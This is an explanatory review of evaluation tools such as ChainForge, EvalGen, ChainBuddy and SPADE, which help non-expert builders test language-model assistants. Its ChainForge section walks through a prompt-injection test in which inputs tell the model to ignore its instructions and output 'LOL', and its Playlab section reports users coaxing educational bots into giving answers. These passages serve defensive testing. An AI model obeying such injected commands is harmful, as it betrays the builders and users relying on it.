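# Evaluation tools for non-expert builders of language model assistants, and criteria drift

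## What does a non-expert who builds an assistant need to test?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text, and a person who can describe a task in writing can turn one into an assistant. That person, the builder, writes the instructions, chooses a model and shares the result, often on a website that requires no coding. Evaluation tools for builders run the instructions many times, show the results side by side and sometimes check them automatically. Two of the best known are ChainForge, which compares prompts and models, and EvalGen, which uses a builder's judgments of results to create automatic checks. Research on these tools has also identified a complication called criteria drift, in which people decide what counts as a good result partly by looking at results.

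For example, a nurse on a surgical ward who has never programmed might want an assistant that puts discharge instructions into plain language. She writes: "Rewrite the instructions below for a patient aged {age}. Use short sentences. Keep every medicine, dose and date. {instructions}" This is a prompt template, a prompt with named gaps, marked here by braces, that take different inputs. Each time she fills the gaps and sends the prompt, the model returns one response, called an output.

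The first output reads well, except that "5 mg twice daily with food" has become "your tablet twice a day". She gives it a thumbs down, which is a grade. Her reason, that the text must keep the dose, is a criterion, which is one quality that an output should have, stated in ordinary language. She soon adds that the text should tell patients whom to ring if the wound turns red, and that it should not frighten anyone. Once she writes the criteria down together, with instructions for scoring them, she has a rubric.

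She cannot keep reading every output, so eventually she wants a computer to apply the criteria. An assertion does this for a single criterion and returns pass or fail. A few lines of code can search the output for "5 mg", but they can't recognise a frightening tone. Criteria like that usually go to an LLM judge, a language model prompted to read the output and give the verdict. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), who introduced EvalGen in *Who Validates the Validators?*, point out that such judges share the faults of the models they assess, so someone has to check the judges too.

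### Why one good reply proves little

Suppose the second output is flawless. The nurse then knows that her assistant can produce a good text, but not much about how often it will. An LLM usually picks each next word partly at random from a set of likely candidates, so the same prompt and input can give different outputs. If her assistant omits a dose in one output out of ten, a single trial will look clean 90% of the time, and ten independent trials will all look clean about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). She would need 29 trials to have more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Comparing two prompts is even harder. If one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 70%, a single trial of each will give them the same verdict in 66% of cases and favor the worse one in 7%.

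Inputs also vary. One patient takes a blood thinner, another's notes give two conflicting appointment dates, and a third's instructions are full of abbreviations that only the ward uses. Thirty error-free runs on one set of notes are poor evidence of how the assistant will handle any of these cases. Arawjo, Swoopes and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *ChainForge* that a builder needs a template that performs consistently across many inputs, and many responses to judge it by, ideally several for each filled prompt.

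Builders also need to test wording. *PromptMaker* (Jiang, Olson and colleagues, 2022) describes a participant who wanted example sentences for vocabulary words. Asking the model to use a given word in a sentence worked badly. Giving it an unfinished line that introduced a sentence using the word worked well, probably because this looked more like the model's training text. The model dated from 2021, and current ones handle plain requests far better, but editing a prompt is still risky. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) notes that people without AI expertise tend to revise a prompt with one scenario in mind, and that the revision can break scenarios that had already worked and that the builder never rechecked. For example, if the nurse adds "be brief" to shorten one rambling output, ten others may lose their wound-care warning.

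### Who counts as a non-expert

Papers on these tools use "non-expert" for people with quite different abilities. Some cannot program. Some are subject experts, such as nurses, teachers or lawyers, who know what a good output looks like in their field. Others are working programmers with no training in machine learning. Arawjo and colleagues mention such developers among the people who use LLMs, along with auditors who check models for bias. These groups can overlap, since a nurse may be a subject expert who cannot program.

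The distinction affects what a tool has to supply and how widely a study's results apply. The nurse can see that a missing dose is dangerous but cannot write the code to check for it. A programmer in the hospital's IT department could easily write that code, but might approve a text that omits a warning a surgeon would insist on.

Knowing a subject also does not make a person good at writing criteria for it. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, report on twelve weeks that one of them spent inside a university team in the summer of 2025. Three developers were building a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching, with help from the university's teaching consultants. The consultants were experienced educators, but their limited knowledge of AI made it hard for them to design evaluation criteria, and the repetitive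 parts of the work tired them. The study covers a single team that had developers on hand, whereas a nurse working alone would have nobody to turn her misgivings into a rubric.

### Early studies: BotDesigner and PromptMaker

For *Why Johnny Can’t Prompt*, the study that later work on novice prompting often returns to, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) built BotDesigner, a tool for making chatbots on top of GPT-3 with natural-language instructions alone. It also let builders test how a bot handled unexpected input across a range of possible conversations. Ten people then tried to make an instructional chatbot with it. Four were professional programmers, three were amateur programmers and three had little or no programming experience, according to AI2050's *Community Perspective*, a profile of co-author Qian Yang by the fellowship programme that partly funded the work.

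The participants tried prompts opportunistically and struggled to make steady progress. They wrote to the model as they would to a person. Repeating an instruction helped with GPT-3, but they were reluctant to do it even after the researchers told them it worked, because it felt impolite.

Shankar and colleagues, one of whom had led the BotDesigner study, report that its users generalised from single failures and threw out prompts that might have been good, although the interface supported systematic tests. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the study for the opposite error, that non-experts trust a prompt after one successful trial. Both errors come from judging a prompt by a single test. A prompt that works nine times in ten will fail its only test one time in ten, and a builder who then discards it will probably replace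 it with something worse. In the AI2050 interview, Yang says it is very dangerous to think ChatGPT can give medical advice because it gave correct-sounding answers to three questions.

The study is weak evidence about people who cannot program, because seven of the ten participants could program to some degree, all ten worked on the same task, and GPT-3 is long out of date. It is better evidence that giving people a way to test does not by itself make them test systematically.

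In 2021, Jiang and colleagues studied a related problem with PromptMaker, an internal Google tool for prototyping with prompts. The eleven participants all worked at Google. Six designers, a content strategist and a program manager used the tool during a three-week sprint, and three front-end engineers, who could program, took part in a separate workshop. Because outputs changed from run to run, participants could not tell whether an edit or chance had made the difference. Some reran a prompt several times to see whether a behaviour was stable, or tested it on subjects they knew well. Others first turned down the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, and raised it again once the results looked reasonable. One participant admitted to just eyeballing the answers.

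The more experienced participants complained instead about having to read a great deal of text and keep it all in mind. They wanted to give outputs a quality score and track it from one version of the prompt to the next, preferably without doing the scoring themselves. But the measures they proposed, such as the number of pronouns in a piece of creative writing, fitted only their own projects. A pronoun count would not help the nurse check doses, and a tool with one universal score would have served neither the nurse nor a novelist, so each builder needs help making their own measures.

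### How builders test now

Since 2025, researchers have studied larger groups of builders, who used newer models and whose assistants reached real users. The fullest record comes from Xiao and colleagues, who ran an online course for educators in higher education. Eighty-seven of them built 214 chatbots on Playlab, a platform where the builder writes a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message. The educators were experts in their subjects. Xiao and colleagues do not report whether they could program, and neither the course nor the platform required it.

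The researchers used an LLM to classify the prompts and more than 17,000 messages, and checked a sample of its work by hand. They sorted the educators' testing into categories borrowed from the ChainForge study. Educators iteratively refined 14% of the bots, meaning that they tested, revised and tested again. Another 29% of the bots received a small number of tests, 39% received casual exploration, and 19% had no substantive testing. The median educator held three test conversations. Of the bots with any test conversations, 61% had all of them within one day.

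Most of these builders tested their bots by chatting with them for a while, and popular products encourage this. *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care* (2026) describes chaplains, who are also subject experts, using GPT Builder, OpenAI's tool for making custom chatbots. In GPT Builder, the builder types a question into a preview pane and reads the reply.

Builders who chat with their own bots mostly try the uses they have in mind. In the Playlab data, 36 bots reached end users, who were college students, instructors and staff. The builders' own conversations had already included 91% of the patterns of ordinary use seen on those bots, but only 26% (6 of 23) of the patterns of adversarial use, such as fishing for answers or getting the bot to ghostwrite an assignment. End users fished for answers on eight bots, and on six of those the builder had never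 tried it. In 92% of the cases where a bot gave an answer outright, its prompt already forbade this.

Xiao and colleagues also found that more heavily tested bots did not have fewer failures after release (rank correlation 0.05). But 36 bots are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and educators who tested a great deal may have been building more difficult bots. The researchers also counted a reply as a success if it matched the system prompt, even if the educator would have graded it bad. They attribute the result to educators testing the wrong situations. This explanation fits the figures on adversarial use, but the sample is too small to confirm it.

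Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026) compared bots more directly with their builders' intentions in *Will It Teach as Intended?*. They gave 27 middle-school teachers about an hour with a no-code authoring tool that included a test chat and a side-by-side comparison of two models. The bots' behaviour matched the persona the teachers had set in 81.5% of cases, their rules in 70.4% and the stated purpose in only 59.3%. Part of the difference may be because a persona is visible in a single reply, whereas a purpose such as making pupils think for themselves may take a whole conversation to judge.

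Compared with the studies of BotDesigner and PromptMaker, these results suggest that the difficulty for novices has shifted from getting a model to understand a request to testing the situations it will meet. The educators' bots did what their prompts specified in 75% of their replies to real users, and the serious gaps were in situations that nobody had tried. Builders' habits seem to have changed much less than the models. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) found that professional teams making LLM products also start informally, with "vibe checks", quick intuitive readings of a few outputs. One practitioner then listed what had pleased or annoyed them in the outputs and turned the list into explicit criteria.

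Some tool makers now make testing hard to skip. In *PromptDecipher*, Koyama, Xiao and Stamper (2026) examined 121 chatbots built by instructors and found almost no systematic testing before publication. (All three also worked on the Playlab study, so this is not independent confirmation.) When a teacher corrects a bad reply in their tool, an LLM revises the system prompt and the tool reruns the tests the chatbot had already passed. The teacher must complete at least one such round before publishing. Whether this makes better chatbots is still unknown, as a trial with hundreds of instructors was only planned for autumn 2026. Botender, which Kuo and colleagues built for online communities, requires no coding and generates awkward scenarios that a group may not have considered. Participants in an experiment found these more useful than standard test cases for spotting possible improvements,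 and six Discord communities then used the system for five days.

Tools like these supply situations to test, but somebody still has to judge the outputs. Once the nurse has more outputs than she can read, a tool has to help her work out which criteria matter and whether an automatic check applies each criterion as she would. She discovered the criterion about doses only because an output broke it, and there may be others that no output has yet brought to mind. Her automatic search for "5 mg" fails a text containing "five milligrams", which she would accept, and passes a text that gives "5 mg" as the dose of the wrong medicine.

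## How does ChainForge let people compare prompts and models?

ChainForge is a free, open-source program for sending many prompts to several models at once and comparing the outputs. Arawjo and colleagues started it because their own lab needed a systematic way to test prompts, and it has been public since early summer 2023. In their view, chat windows and simple "playgrounds" were good for trying out ideas but handled one prompt at a time. Testing software could run many prompts, but its users had to write configuration files, type commands or know a programming library. With ChainForge's graphical interface, they tried to support both trying out ideas and testing many prompts in one tool.

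Arawjo and colleagues acknowledge that ChainForge's two purposes, evaluation and exploration, conflict, because careful evaluation requires a fixed question and people who are exploring change the question as well as the prompt and the model. They mostly favored exploration. Their main goal was evaluation on demand rather than evaluation fit for a research paper, and in the project's README they describe the comparisons as "quick-and-dirty".

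### From a template to a table of outputs

A ChainForge user places boxes called nodes on a canvas and joins them with lines that carry each node's results to the next. Programmers call this data flow. Input nodes hold the text that fills a template, prompt nodes send the filled template to models, evaluator nodes score the outputs, and visualiser nodes plot the scores.

The nurse would start by pasting her template into a prompt node. ChainForge turns each name in braces, here {age} and {instructions}, into a connection point on the node. She could then type her values into TextFields nodes, one value per field, and draw a line from each node to the matching connection point. But ChainForge normally fills the template with every possible combination of values, which would pair one patient's age with another patient's instructions. To keep each patient's values together, she needs a Tabular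 Data node, a small spreadsheet that fills the template one row at a time.

Next she picks the models and sets how many responses she wants to each prompt. Hovering over the Run button shows how many queries ChainForge will send, which is useful when a provider charges for each one. The outputs appear in the response inspector, a window that displays them as a list or a table and can group them by model or by input. With one row per patient and one column per model, she can read several versions of the same instructions across a row. This layout reflects variation theory, which influenced the design and holds that people understand something better when they see cases that differ in only one respect.

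Comparing two wordings of a prompt takes one more step, which Arawjo and colleagues call prompt template chaining. The nurse reduces the template in her prompt node to a single gap, {wording}, and connects it to a TextFields node with two fields. One field reads "Rewrite these instructions in plain language: {instructions}". The other reads "List every medicine and dose, then explain each in plain language: {instructions}". ChainForge fills {instructions} in both wordings and passes the results to the prompt node, so the model gets every patient's notes with each wording. Templates can nest to any depth. This saves a lot of copying, but she has to think of one prompt as a value that fills a gap in another.

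### How quickly the outputs multiply

Arawjo and colleagues give the number of queries, and so of outputs, as a product:

outputs = prompts × models × responses per prompt × max(1, chat histories)

"Prompts" here means filled prompts, counted after ChainForge has combined all the inputs. The last factor is for testing chatbots, and it is the number of existing conversations in which the user sends a new message as the next turn. If there are no conversations, the factor is 1, because a factor of 0 would make the whole product 0.

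The main example in the ChainForge paper is a fictional developer called Farah, who is building a writing assistant. Its users highlight some text and press a button to expand, shorten or rewrite it. She worries about prompt injection, in which the model follows commands in the highlighted text instead of hers. She puts her three commands in one TextFields node and four inputs in another, some of which contain a command to ignore the instructions and just output "LOL". Combining them makes 12 prompts. She requests three responses to each prompt from each of four models, for a total of 144 outputs. A one-line check marks an attack as successful if the output starts with "LOL", and a visualiser node plots the success rate for each model.

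Farah is fictional, but the scores in her example are real and come from 2023 models. GPT-4 resisted best, with GPT-3.5 close behind, and Farah's team chooses GPT-3.5 because it is cheaper. The experiment took fifteen minutes to set up.

That is a reasonable first look, but each model produced only 36 of the 144 outputs. If a model resisted in 32 of 36 independent trials, its true rate of resistance could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 96%. The real uncertainty is greater because Farah's trials are not independent. Each prompt produced three responses, and the 36 responses draw on only four inputs. Generating more responses per prompt would not test the attacks she had not thought of. The check can also miss a successful attack, since it would count an output that begins "Sure! LOL" as resistance.

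If the nurse tested two prompt wordings for 20 patients on three models, with five responses per prompt, the test would produce 600 outputs. Reading them all at 30 seconds each would take five hours. ChainForge makes it easy to produce more outputs than anyone will read, so most people who run a large test will need some automatic scoring.

### Three ways to score

Programmers can write a code evaluator, a short JavaScript or Python function that ChainForge runs on every output. People who don't program can use a Simple Evaluator, which has ready-made checks, such as whether an output contains given text. For qualities that neither can capture, an LLM Scorer sends each output and the user's instructions to an LLM judge. The developers added the LLM Scorer in the summer of 2023. Before that, according to a copy of the change log kept by Safety CLI, a security service for software packages,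 people had to feed the outputs into a second prompt and write code to process the verdicts.

A fixed search for "5 mg" would not work across the nurse's 20 patients, because each has different doses. She could add a column to her table with the dose each text must contain, then check each output against its own row. This check would still give the wrong result when a dose is written in words or attached to the wrong medicine. A code evaluator could handle some of these cases, and ChainForge can generate the code from a description, but she could not read the code to see whether it was right. An LLM Scorer would handle both cases better, and EvalGen, an extension of ChainForge, helps people check such a scorer's results.

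A builder will have several criteria, and originally each needed its own evaluator node. In April 2024, according to ChainForge's *Releases* (2025), the developers added a Multi-Eval node that holds several evaluators, each based on code or an LLM judge, and shows their scores in separate columns. They called it a beta version, partly because its scores did not yet work with the plotting node.

### The 2023 studies

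Arawjo and colleagues ran two studies of ChainForge in 2023. In the first, 21 participants, all but two with programming experience, came to the lab for 75-minute sessions. They did a set task and then used the tool on a question of their own. These questions ranged from what models know about the properties of materials to whether outputs show subtle biases in different languages. In the second study, the researchers interviewed eight people who were already using ChainForge for their own work.

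Drawing on both studies, they distinguished three modes of work. In opportunistic exploration, a person sends a few prompts, reads the outputs and changes whatever seems worth changing, including the question. In limited evaluation, the person has tired of reading and builds a rough automatic check, usually of one easily tested quality on a small set of inputs. In iterative refinement, the checks and criteria are largely in place, and the person uses them to judge successive changes to the prompt or extends the test to more inputs. Farah's "LOL" test is a limited evaluation. It would become iterative refinement if her team reran it after every change to the commands.

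About half of the lab participants never moved beyond exploration. A short session gives people little reason to build a test they will not use again, so this figure alone is weak evidence about ordinary work. However, the Playlab educators, who had real chatbots to maintain, seldom reached iterative refinement either. ChainForge may also make exploration more comfortable, since its inspector shows many outputs at once and users can compare them without deciding what to measure.

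Many of the eight people interviewed used ChainForge in a way its makers had not planned for, to prototype data-processing pipelines in which a model handles a large batch of texts, for example by extracting facts from each one. Others were auditing models. They needed to export their data and share their work with colleagues, but had trouble doing both. Some had extended ChainForge's source code, so at least some of the group could program well. All eight had chosen the tool and kept using it, so their interviews help show what it is good for, but not how many others tried it and gave up.

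### Same outputs, different choices

In the lab study's set task, everyone had the same scenario, the same two criteria and the same outputs, which the researchers had collected from three models in advance. Eight participants chose PaLM 2, seven chose GPT-4 and six chose Claude 2.

Since the outputs were identical, randomness in the models cannot explain the split. Arawjo and colleagues conclude that people interpret and rank the same criteria in very different ways. To illustrate the effect of ranking, suppose two people agree that one model scores 9 for tone and 5 for brevity, and that another scores 6 and 8. With equal weights, both models average 7. If one person gives tone 70% of the weight, they would choose the first model, which gets 7.8 against 6.6. If the other gives brevity 70%, they would choose the second, which gets 7.4 against 6.2.

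The split could also mean that the participants found the models about equally good and picked more or less at random, which would give each model seven votes on average. To tell a stable difference in taste from a near tie, researchers would have to ask the same people to choose again, ideally with new outputs. Either way, a team that lets one member choose the model largely gets that member's preference.

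This limits what any comparison tool can settle. ChainForge can show the nurse that one model keeps more of the doses and another writes more plainly, but she has to judge, for her patients, how much plainer the writing must be to make up for a missing dose. If she relies on a single overall score, whoever set the weights has made that decision for her. The Multi-Eval node at least keeps the choice visible by showing the scores in separate columns.

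When they had the chance to improve a prompt, thirteen of the 21 participants only varied the one they had been given. The starting prompt and the short session probably encouraged this. But a side-by-side comparison can only show which of the prompts someone has written works best. If the nurse tests six versions of "rewrite this in plain language", she may find the best of the six and never learn that asking for a list of medicines first would have worked better.

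### How much coding does it take?

Arawjo and colleagues describe ChainForge as requiring "minimal to no coding". This is accurate for setting up a comparison, since someone can choose models, fill a template, read the outputs in a table and apply a simple text check without writing code. It is harder to defend as a claim that people who do not program can run a sound evaluation on their own, because the lab study included only two such people. Even if both had succeeded at everything, that result would occur a quarter of the time if only half of non-programmers could succeed.

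Participants had trouble with template variables and with scaling up their tests. Both tasks draw on habits that programming teaches, even though neither involves code. To use a variable, a person has to separate the part of a request that changes from the part that stays the same, and name the changing part. To scale up a test, they have to consider where the prompt might fail beyond their own example, then find or invent examples of those cases. The nurse has seen many unusual patients but may never have practiced describing such cases as rows in a table.

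The researchers were also present during the lab sessions, so participants who got stuck on a template had someone to ask and a reason to continue, when they might have given up at home. The sessions therefore show what people could do with ChainForge under favourable conditions. The interviews partly make up for this, since those users had managed without a researcher, but some of them were evidently skilled programmers.

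A later experiment, mainly with people who could program, suggests that coding is only part of the difficulty. Twelve participants took a tutorial on ChainForge and were then asked to build a test that would find the best prompt for a task. Ten came from computer science or engineering, and on average they rated their knowledge of Python 3.8 out of 5. When they worked in plain ChainForge, two-thirds of their tests did not compare two prompts, and only one participant ran an evaluator. Some may have run out of time, since they had just twelve minutes, but the tutorial had already shown them a very similar solution.

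### ChainBuddy and the blank page

That experiment was the user study of ChainBuddy, an assistant inside ChainForge that drafts a test for the user. Arawjo and colleagues had concluded that people needed more help conceiving and planning a test. In *ChainBuddy*, Zhang and Arawjo (2024) call this difficulty a "blank page problem", in which people do not know where to begin.

The user types what they want to find out into ChainBuddy's chat window. ChainBuddy replies with a form of up to three questions about the goal, the requirements and anything ambiguous, any of which the user can skip. An earlier version kept asking questions one after another, which people in pilot tests found slow and stressful. When the user presses a button, ChainBuddy passes the request to a planner, a language model prompted to decide which nodes the test needs and how they connect. Other prompted models each fill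 in one node, and a last group joins the nodes and lays them out on the canvas. After 10 to 20 seconds, the user has a working draft whose inputs, prompts, models and evaluators they can edit.

Zhang and Arawjo first tried it on 27 written requests, without the questions. Six people with prompt engineering experience rated the drafts from 1 to 5, with two people rating each draft. The average was 4.09, where 4 meant the draft met the request with only one or two minor problems. But the system should have been able to handle all the requests, and the raters agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance (a weighted kappa of 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement). The most common complaint was about the evaluators, in 14 drafts. The prompts for LLM judges could be too vague, and code checks could be so strict that they failed acceptable outputs with different formatting.

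In the user study, each of the twelve participants did one task with ChainBuddy and one without, in varying order. One task was to find a prompt that makes emails more professional, and the other was to find a prompt that condenses long paragraphs into tweets. The same experts then rated the resulting tests without knowing which were made with ChainBuddy.

Tests made with ChainBuddy's help were rated significantly higher, and only one of them failed to compare two prompts. Participants also found the work less mentally demanding with ChainBuddy and felt more confident. Six ran evaluators and inspected the results when they had ChainBuddy, compared with one without it. Participants did not finish significantly faster with ChainBuddy. Some spent five minutes or more in the chat, though they spent much less time typing example inputs.

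The study had twelve participants and two similar tasks, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of test. Its clearest result is that ChainBuddy's users built the comparison they had been asked for much more often. This is useful, but the tests still depended heavily on ChainBuddy's choices. Eight participants made only minimal edits to a draft, and only one edited the example inputs ChainBuddy had generated. If the nurse accepted invented patients in the same way, her test would probably lack the oddities that make real notes difficult.

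Participants rated their own success about the same with and without ChainBuddy, although the experts saw a large difference. Zhang and Arawjo compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill in a field overestimate their work in it. The two groups may have used different standards, since a participant could count a half-built test as a success after twelve minutes with an unfamiliar program. But in the one assisted test that lacked a comparison, the participant evidently could not find and fix the mistake. People who can't tell that their own test is incomplete will have the same difficulty with a test drafted for them, and they may check it less carefully if it looks neat.

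### ChainForge in 2026

ChainForge has gained many features since the 2023 studies. Users can now vary a model's settings as they would a prompt, so they can compare several system prompts or temperatures in one run. They can have a model generate a table of inputs from a description and then add rows or columns. ChainForge's release notes also list sorting and filtering in the response inspector, local saving of tests, password encryption for saved files, and image inputs for models from four providers. People can use the program on its website without installing anything, but some newer features, such as the sidebar of saved tests, work only in the locally installed version, which needs Python 3.10 or later.

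ChainForge's development has slowed but not stopped. The latest release, version 0.3.6, dates from May 2025, and a version-tracking page, *github ianarawjo/ChainForge v0.3.5*, still listed it as the newest about a year later. In May 2026, the page *ianarawjo/ChainForge* on beam, an automated tracker of AI projects, showed about 3,000 stars (users' bookmarks on the code-hosting site GitHub), 14 contributors and a code change within the previous two weeks. An earlier copy of the page from the same month showed the last change as six months old. The release notes up to version 0.3.6 do not mention ChainBuddy, so it is probably not in the standard program.

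Slow upkeep matters for ChainForge because it depends on services that other companies keep changing. Willison (2024), a programmer, tried it in November 2024 and found that it worked with OpenAI's models but returned errors for Anthropic's. The last models announced by name in the release notes are GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from April 2025. Users can enter other models in the settings or write code to connect to one themselves.

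## How does EvalGen turn a builder's grades into automatic checks?

ChainForge runs a check on every output, but the builder has to come up with the check and find out whether its results match her own judgment. EvalGen does part of both jobs. A language model suggests criteria and drafts several possible checks for each one, the builder grades some outputs, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match her grades. Shankar and colleagues intended EvalGen for developers, and only experienced developers took part in their user study, but they did not want users to have to write code or prompts for a judge model themselves.

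### From criteria to a report card

The nurse would attach a Multi-Eval node to her prompt node and press a button to generate criteria. A window then opens with three options. With Infer, GPT-4 reads her prompt template and suggests criteria. With Manual, she writes her own. With Grade First, she grades at least five outputs before going on to the criteria.

On the criteria screen, each criterion has a title, a description and a switch that sets whether code or an LLM judge will check it. She can edit, delete or add criteria. The suggested criteria come from her template, so they would probably include the short sentences and unchanged doses she has already asked for there. The template does not mention whom to ring about a red wound, so she would probably have to add that criterion herself.

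When she presses "Implement It", GPT-4 writes several candidate assertions for each criterion. For the doses, one candidate might search the output for any number followed by "mg". Another might compare the numbers in the output with those in the patient's notes, and a third might ask an LLM judge whether every medicine still has its dose. With several candidates, it is more likely that one will match what she meant. It also guards against faulty code, since GPT-4 sometimes called functions that did not exist. EvalGen runs each candidate on the outputs as soon as GPT-4 writes it and discards any that crash.

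While this happens, the nurse grades outputs. EvalGen shows her one at a time, with the prompt and inputs that produced it, and she marks it good or bad. She can type a reason for a bad grade and change earlier grades. After the criteria screen, she can grade as many outputs as she likes, and she stops by pressing a button labelled "I'm Tired". An early version had a progress bar, but Shankar and colleagues removed it from this screen because it might make people think they were finished and stop grading while they still had to wait.

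For each criterion, EvalGen picks the candidate assertion that best matches the builder's grades. She can limit how often an assertion may fail outputs she graded good, and EvalGen leaves out candidates that exceed the limit. A report card shows how well each assertion, and the whole set, matches her grades. The assertions then go into the Multi-Eval node, where she can edit them and run them on all her outputs, including those she never graded.

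EvalGen uses the builder's grades to choose among the candidate checks, but not to change them. If every candidate rests on the same misreading of a criterion, more grading cannot help. Some participants in the user study were puzzled that their grades made so little difference.

### Which output comes next

The nurse will grade only a small part of her outputs, so it matters which ones she sees. If 16 outputs picked at random included no bad ones, she couldn't tell from her grades whether an assertion catches bad outputs. EvalGen therefore tries to predict which outputs are bad before she grades them.

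The prediction depends on selectivity, which is the share of outputs that an assertion passes. An assertion that fails everything has a selectivity of 0, and its verdict on any one output is worthless. If an assertion passes nearly everything, a failure is more informative. EvalGen gives each output a score by adding up the selectivity of every assertion that fails it:

score = sum, over all assertions, of selectivity × (1 if the assertion fails the output, 0 if it passes)

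Suppose the nurse has three assertions, which pass 90%, 70% and 10% of her outputs. An output scores 0.9 if it fails only the first, 0.1 if it fails only the third, and 1.6 if it fails only the first two. It scores 0 if it passes all three.

Shankar and colleagues evidently meant this formula but printed a different one, both in the preprint of April 2024 and in the version published that October. The printed formula multiplies each assertion's selectivity by its result, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so it adds up passes. Yet they explain that a score of 0 means no assertion has failed the output, which is only true if the sum runs over failures. With the printed formula, the output that passes all three of the nurse's assertions would get the highest score, 1.7, and the output that fails the first two would get 0.1.

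The error probably has little effect on EvalGen itself. Once every assertion has run on every output, the printed score equals a fixed total (here 1.7) minus the intended score, so it ranks the outputs in reverse order. EvalGen's sampler alternates between the highest and lowest scores to try to collect both bad and good outputs, so it would draw from the same two ends either way. But someone who used the printed formula to review the most likely failures first would start with the outputs least likely to be bad.

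Shankar and colleagues decided against taking outputs from the middle of the ranking, although researchers who want to learn the most from each label often pick the cases a system is least sure about. An output with a middling score may just have failed an assertion that many outputs fail, rather than being on the border between good and bad. Low scores also cover outputs of very different quality, because a bad output scores 0 if no assertion checks for what is wrong with it.

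### Coverage, false failures and the alignment score

EvalGen uses two rates to compare assertions with the builder's grades. Each rate can be calculated for one assertion or for a whole set, and an output fails the set if it fails at least one assertion.

coverage = bad outputs that fail ÷ all bad outputs

false failure rate (FFR) = good outputs that fail ÷ all good outputs

"Bad" and "good" here are the builder's own grades. Adding an assertion to a set can raise either rate but never lower it. A builder who keeps adding checks will therefore catch more bad outputs, but will usually also fail more good ones.

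The alignment score combines the two rates in a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either of its parts is low:

alignment score = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) ÷ (coverage + 1 − FFR)

An assertion that fails every output has perfect coverage but scores 0 because its FFR is 1. An assertion that passes every output also scores 0, because its coverage is 0. An ordinary average would give each of these useless checks 0.5.

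Suppose the nurse grades 16 outputs, 10 good and 6 bad. Four of the bad ones lost a dose, and the other two don't mention whom to ring about the wound. Assertion A, an LLM judge that looks for missing doses, fails the four outputs that lost a dose and two good ones that write the dose in words. Its coverage is 4/6, or 0.67, its FFR is 2/10, or 0.20, and its alignment score is 0.73. Assertion B, a line of code that searches for the ward's phone number, fails only the two outputs that don't mention whom to ring. Together, A and B fail all six bad outputs and the same two good ones, which gives a coverage of 1.00, an FFR of 0.20 and an alignment score of 0.89.

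On its own, B scores 0.50, even though its results are all correct for the criterion it checks. Its coverage is only 2/6 because the other four bad outputs were bad for a reason B does not check. Low scores for individual assertions are normal when a builder has several criteria, and the score of the whole set is more informative.

A builder would also get an alignment score of about 0.50 by tossing a coin for each output, since the coin would fail half the bad outputs and half the good ones. B has the same score but never fails a good output. To see the difference, the nurse has to look at coverage and FFR separately, and EvalGen's report card shows both for the whole set.

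Shankar and colleagues call the alignment score the F1 score, but it differs from the standard machine learning measure of that name. F1 combines coverage with precision, the share of failed outputs that really are bad. Unlike the alignment score, precision depends on how common bad outputs are. The alignment score is therefore convenient during grading, because EvalGen's sampler deliberately changes the mix of good and bad outputs, but it can mislead the builder once the assistant is in use. In the nurse's sample, the pair A and B failed eight outputs, two of them wrongly. If only 10 of the next 100 outputs are bad and the rates hold, the pair will fail all 10, plus 18 of the 90 good ones. Nearly two-thirds of her warnings would then be false, with the alignment score still at 0.89.

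### SPADE and the history of a prompt

EvalGen uses an algorithm adapted from SPADE, an earlier system that drafts assertions without asking anyone for criteria. In *SPADE*, Shankar, Li and colleagues (2024) observed that developers who see a bad output often respond by adding an instruction to the prompt. The successive versions of a prompt are therefore a record of what its author wants.

Their example is a prompt template for writing a note that recommends a film. The third version adds an instruction to be concise, the fourth adds a limit of 100 words, and the seventh adds a ban on mentioning race or other sensitive attributes. SPADE compares each version with the one before it to find the difference, or prompt delta. Each added instruction suggests something to check. To see what such changes usually contain, the researchers studied 19 applications built by users of LangChain, a company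 that makes software for building with LLMs. About a third of the categories they assigned to the changes concerned structure, such as output format. The rest concerned content, often instructions to include or leave out something specific.

SPADE uses GPT-4 to turn each delta into plain-language criteria, and then to write Python functions that check them. Some of these functions send a yes-or-no question to an LLM judge. SPADE uses the whole prompt history rather than just the latest prompt, partly because developers sometimes delete an instruction to save money but still expect the behaviour. If a criterion is vague, GPT-4 can write several functions for it. For "concise", one function might check that the response has no more than three sentences, another might count words, and a third might use an LLM judge.

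A few versions of a prompt can lead to more than 50 candidates, many of them redundant or wrong. For example, to check that a chatbot avoids unrelated ideas, GPT-4 wrote code that searched the reply for phrases such as "unrelated". When the researchers kept every candidate, at least one of them failed every output, including all the good ones. SPADE therefore needs a set of outputs that someone has already labelled good or bad, and uses it to solve this problem:

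keep as few assertions as possible, with coverage ≥ α and FFR ≤ τ

The developer sets the minimum acceptable coverage, α, and the maximum acceptable FFR, τ. SPADE assigns each candidate a variable, 1 if kept and 0 if dropped, and passes the problem to a standard solver, which took at most just over a second.

When labels are scarce, choosing the smallest set of assertions can discard useful ones. If none of the labelled outputs is too long, for example, a sound check on length catches nothing and SPADE drops it. A second version of SPADE reduces this risk by using subsumption. One assertion subsumes another if it catches everything the other would catch. For instance, a check that the output is a list of at least two items subsumes a check that the output is a list. The second version minimises the number of assertions kept plus the number of dropped assertions that no kept assertion subsumes.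 It therefore discards an assertion only if another makes it unnecessary or if keeping it would cause too many false failures. GPT-4 identifies which assertions subsume which, and on average 82% of the pairs it named were correct.

Shankar and colleagues tested this version on nine applications with about 75 labelled outputs each, setting α at 0.6 and τ at 0.25. They compared it with a simple filter that kept every candidate whose own FFR was within the limit. On average, the simple filter kept 56% of the candidates and failed 32% of the good outputs, while SPADE kept 42% and failed 10%. The paper's headline figures of 14% fewer assertions and 21% fewer false failures are these differences in percentage points. The simple filter exceeded the FFR limit on four of the nine applications because false failures add up across assertions. In one of these four, which suggested outfits, it kept 67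 assertions that were each within the 25% limit but together failed 88% of the good outputs.

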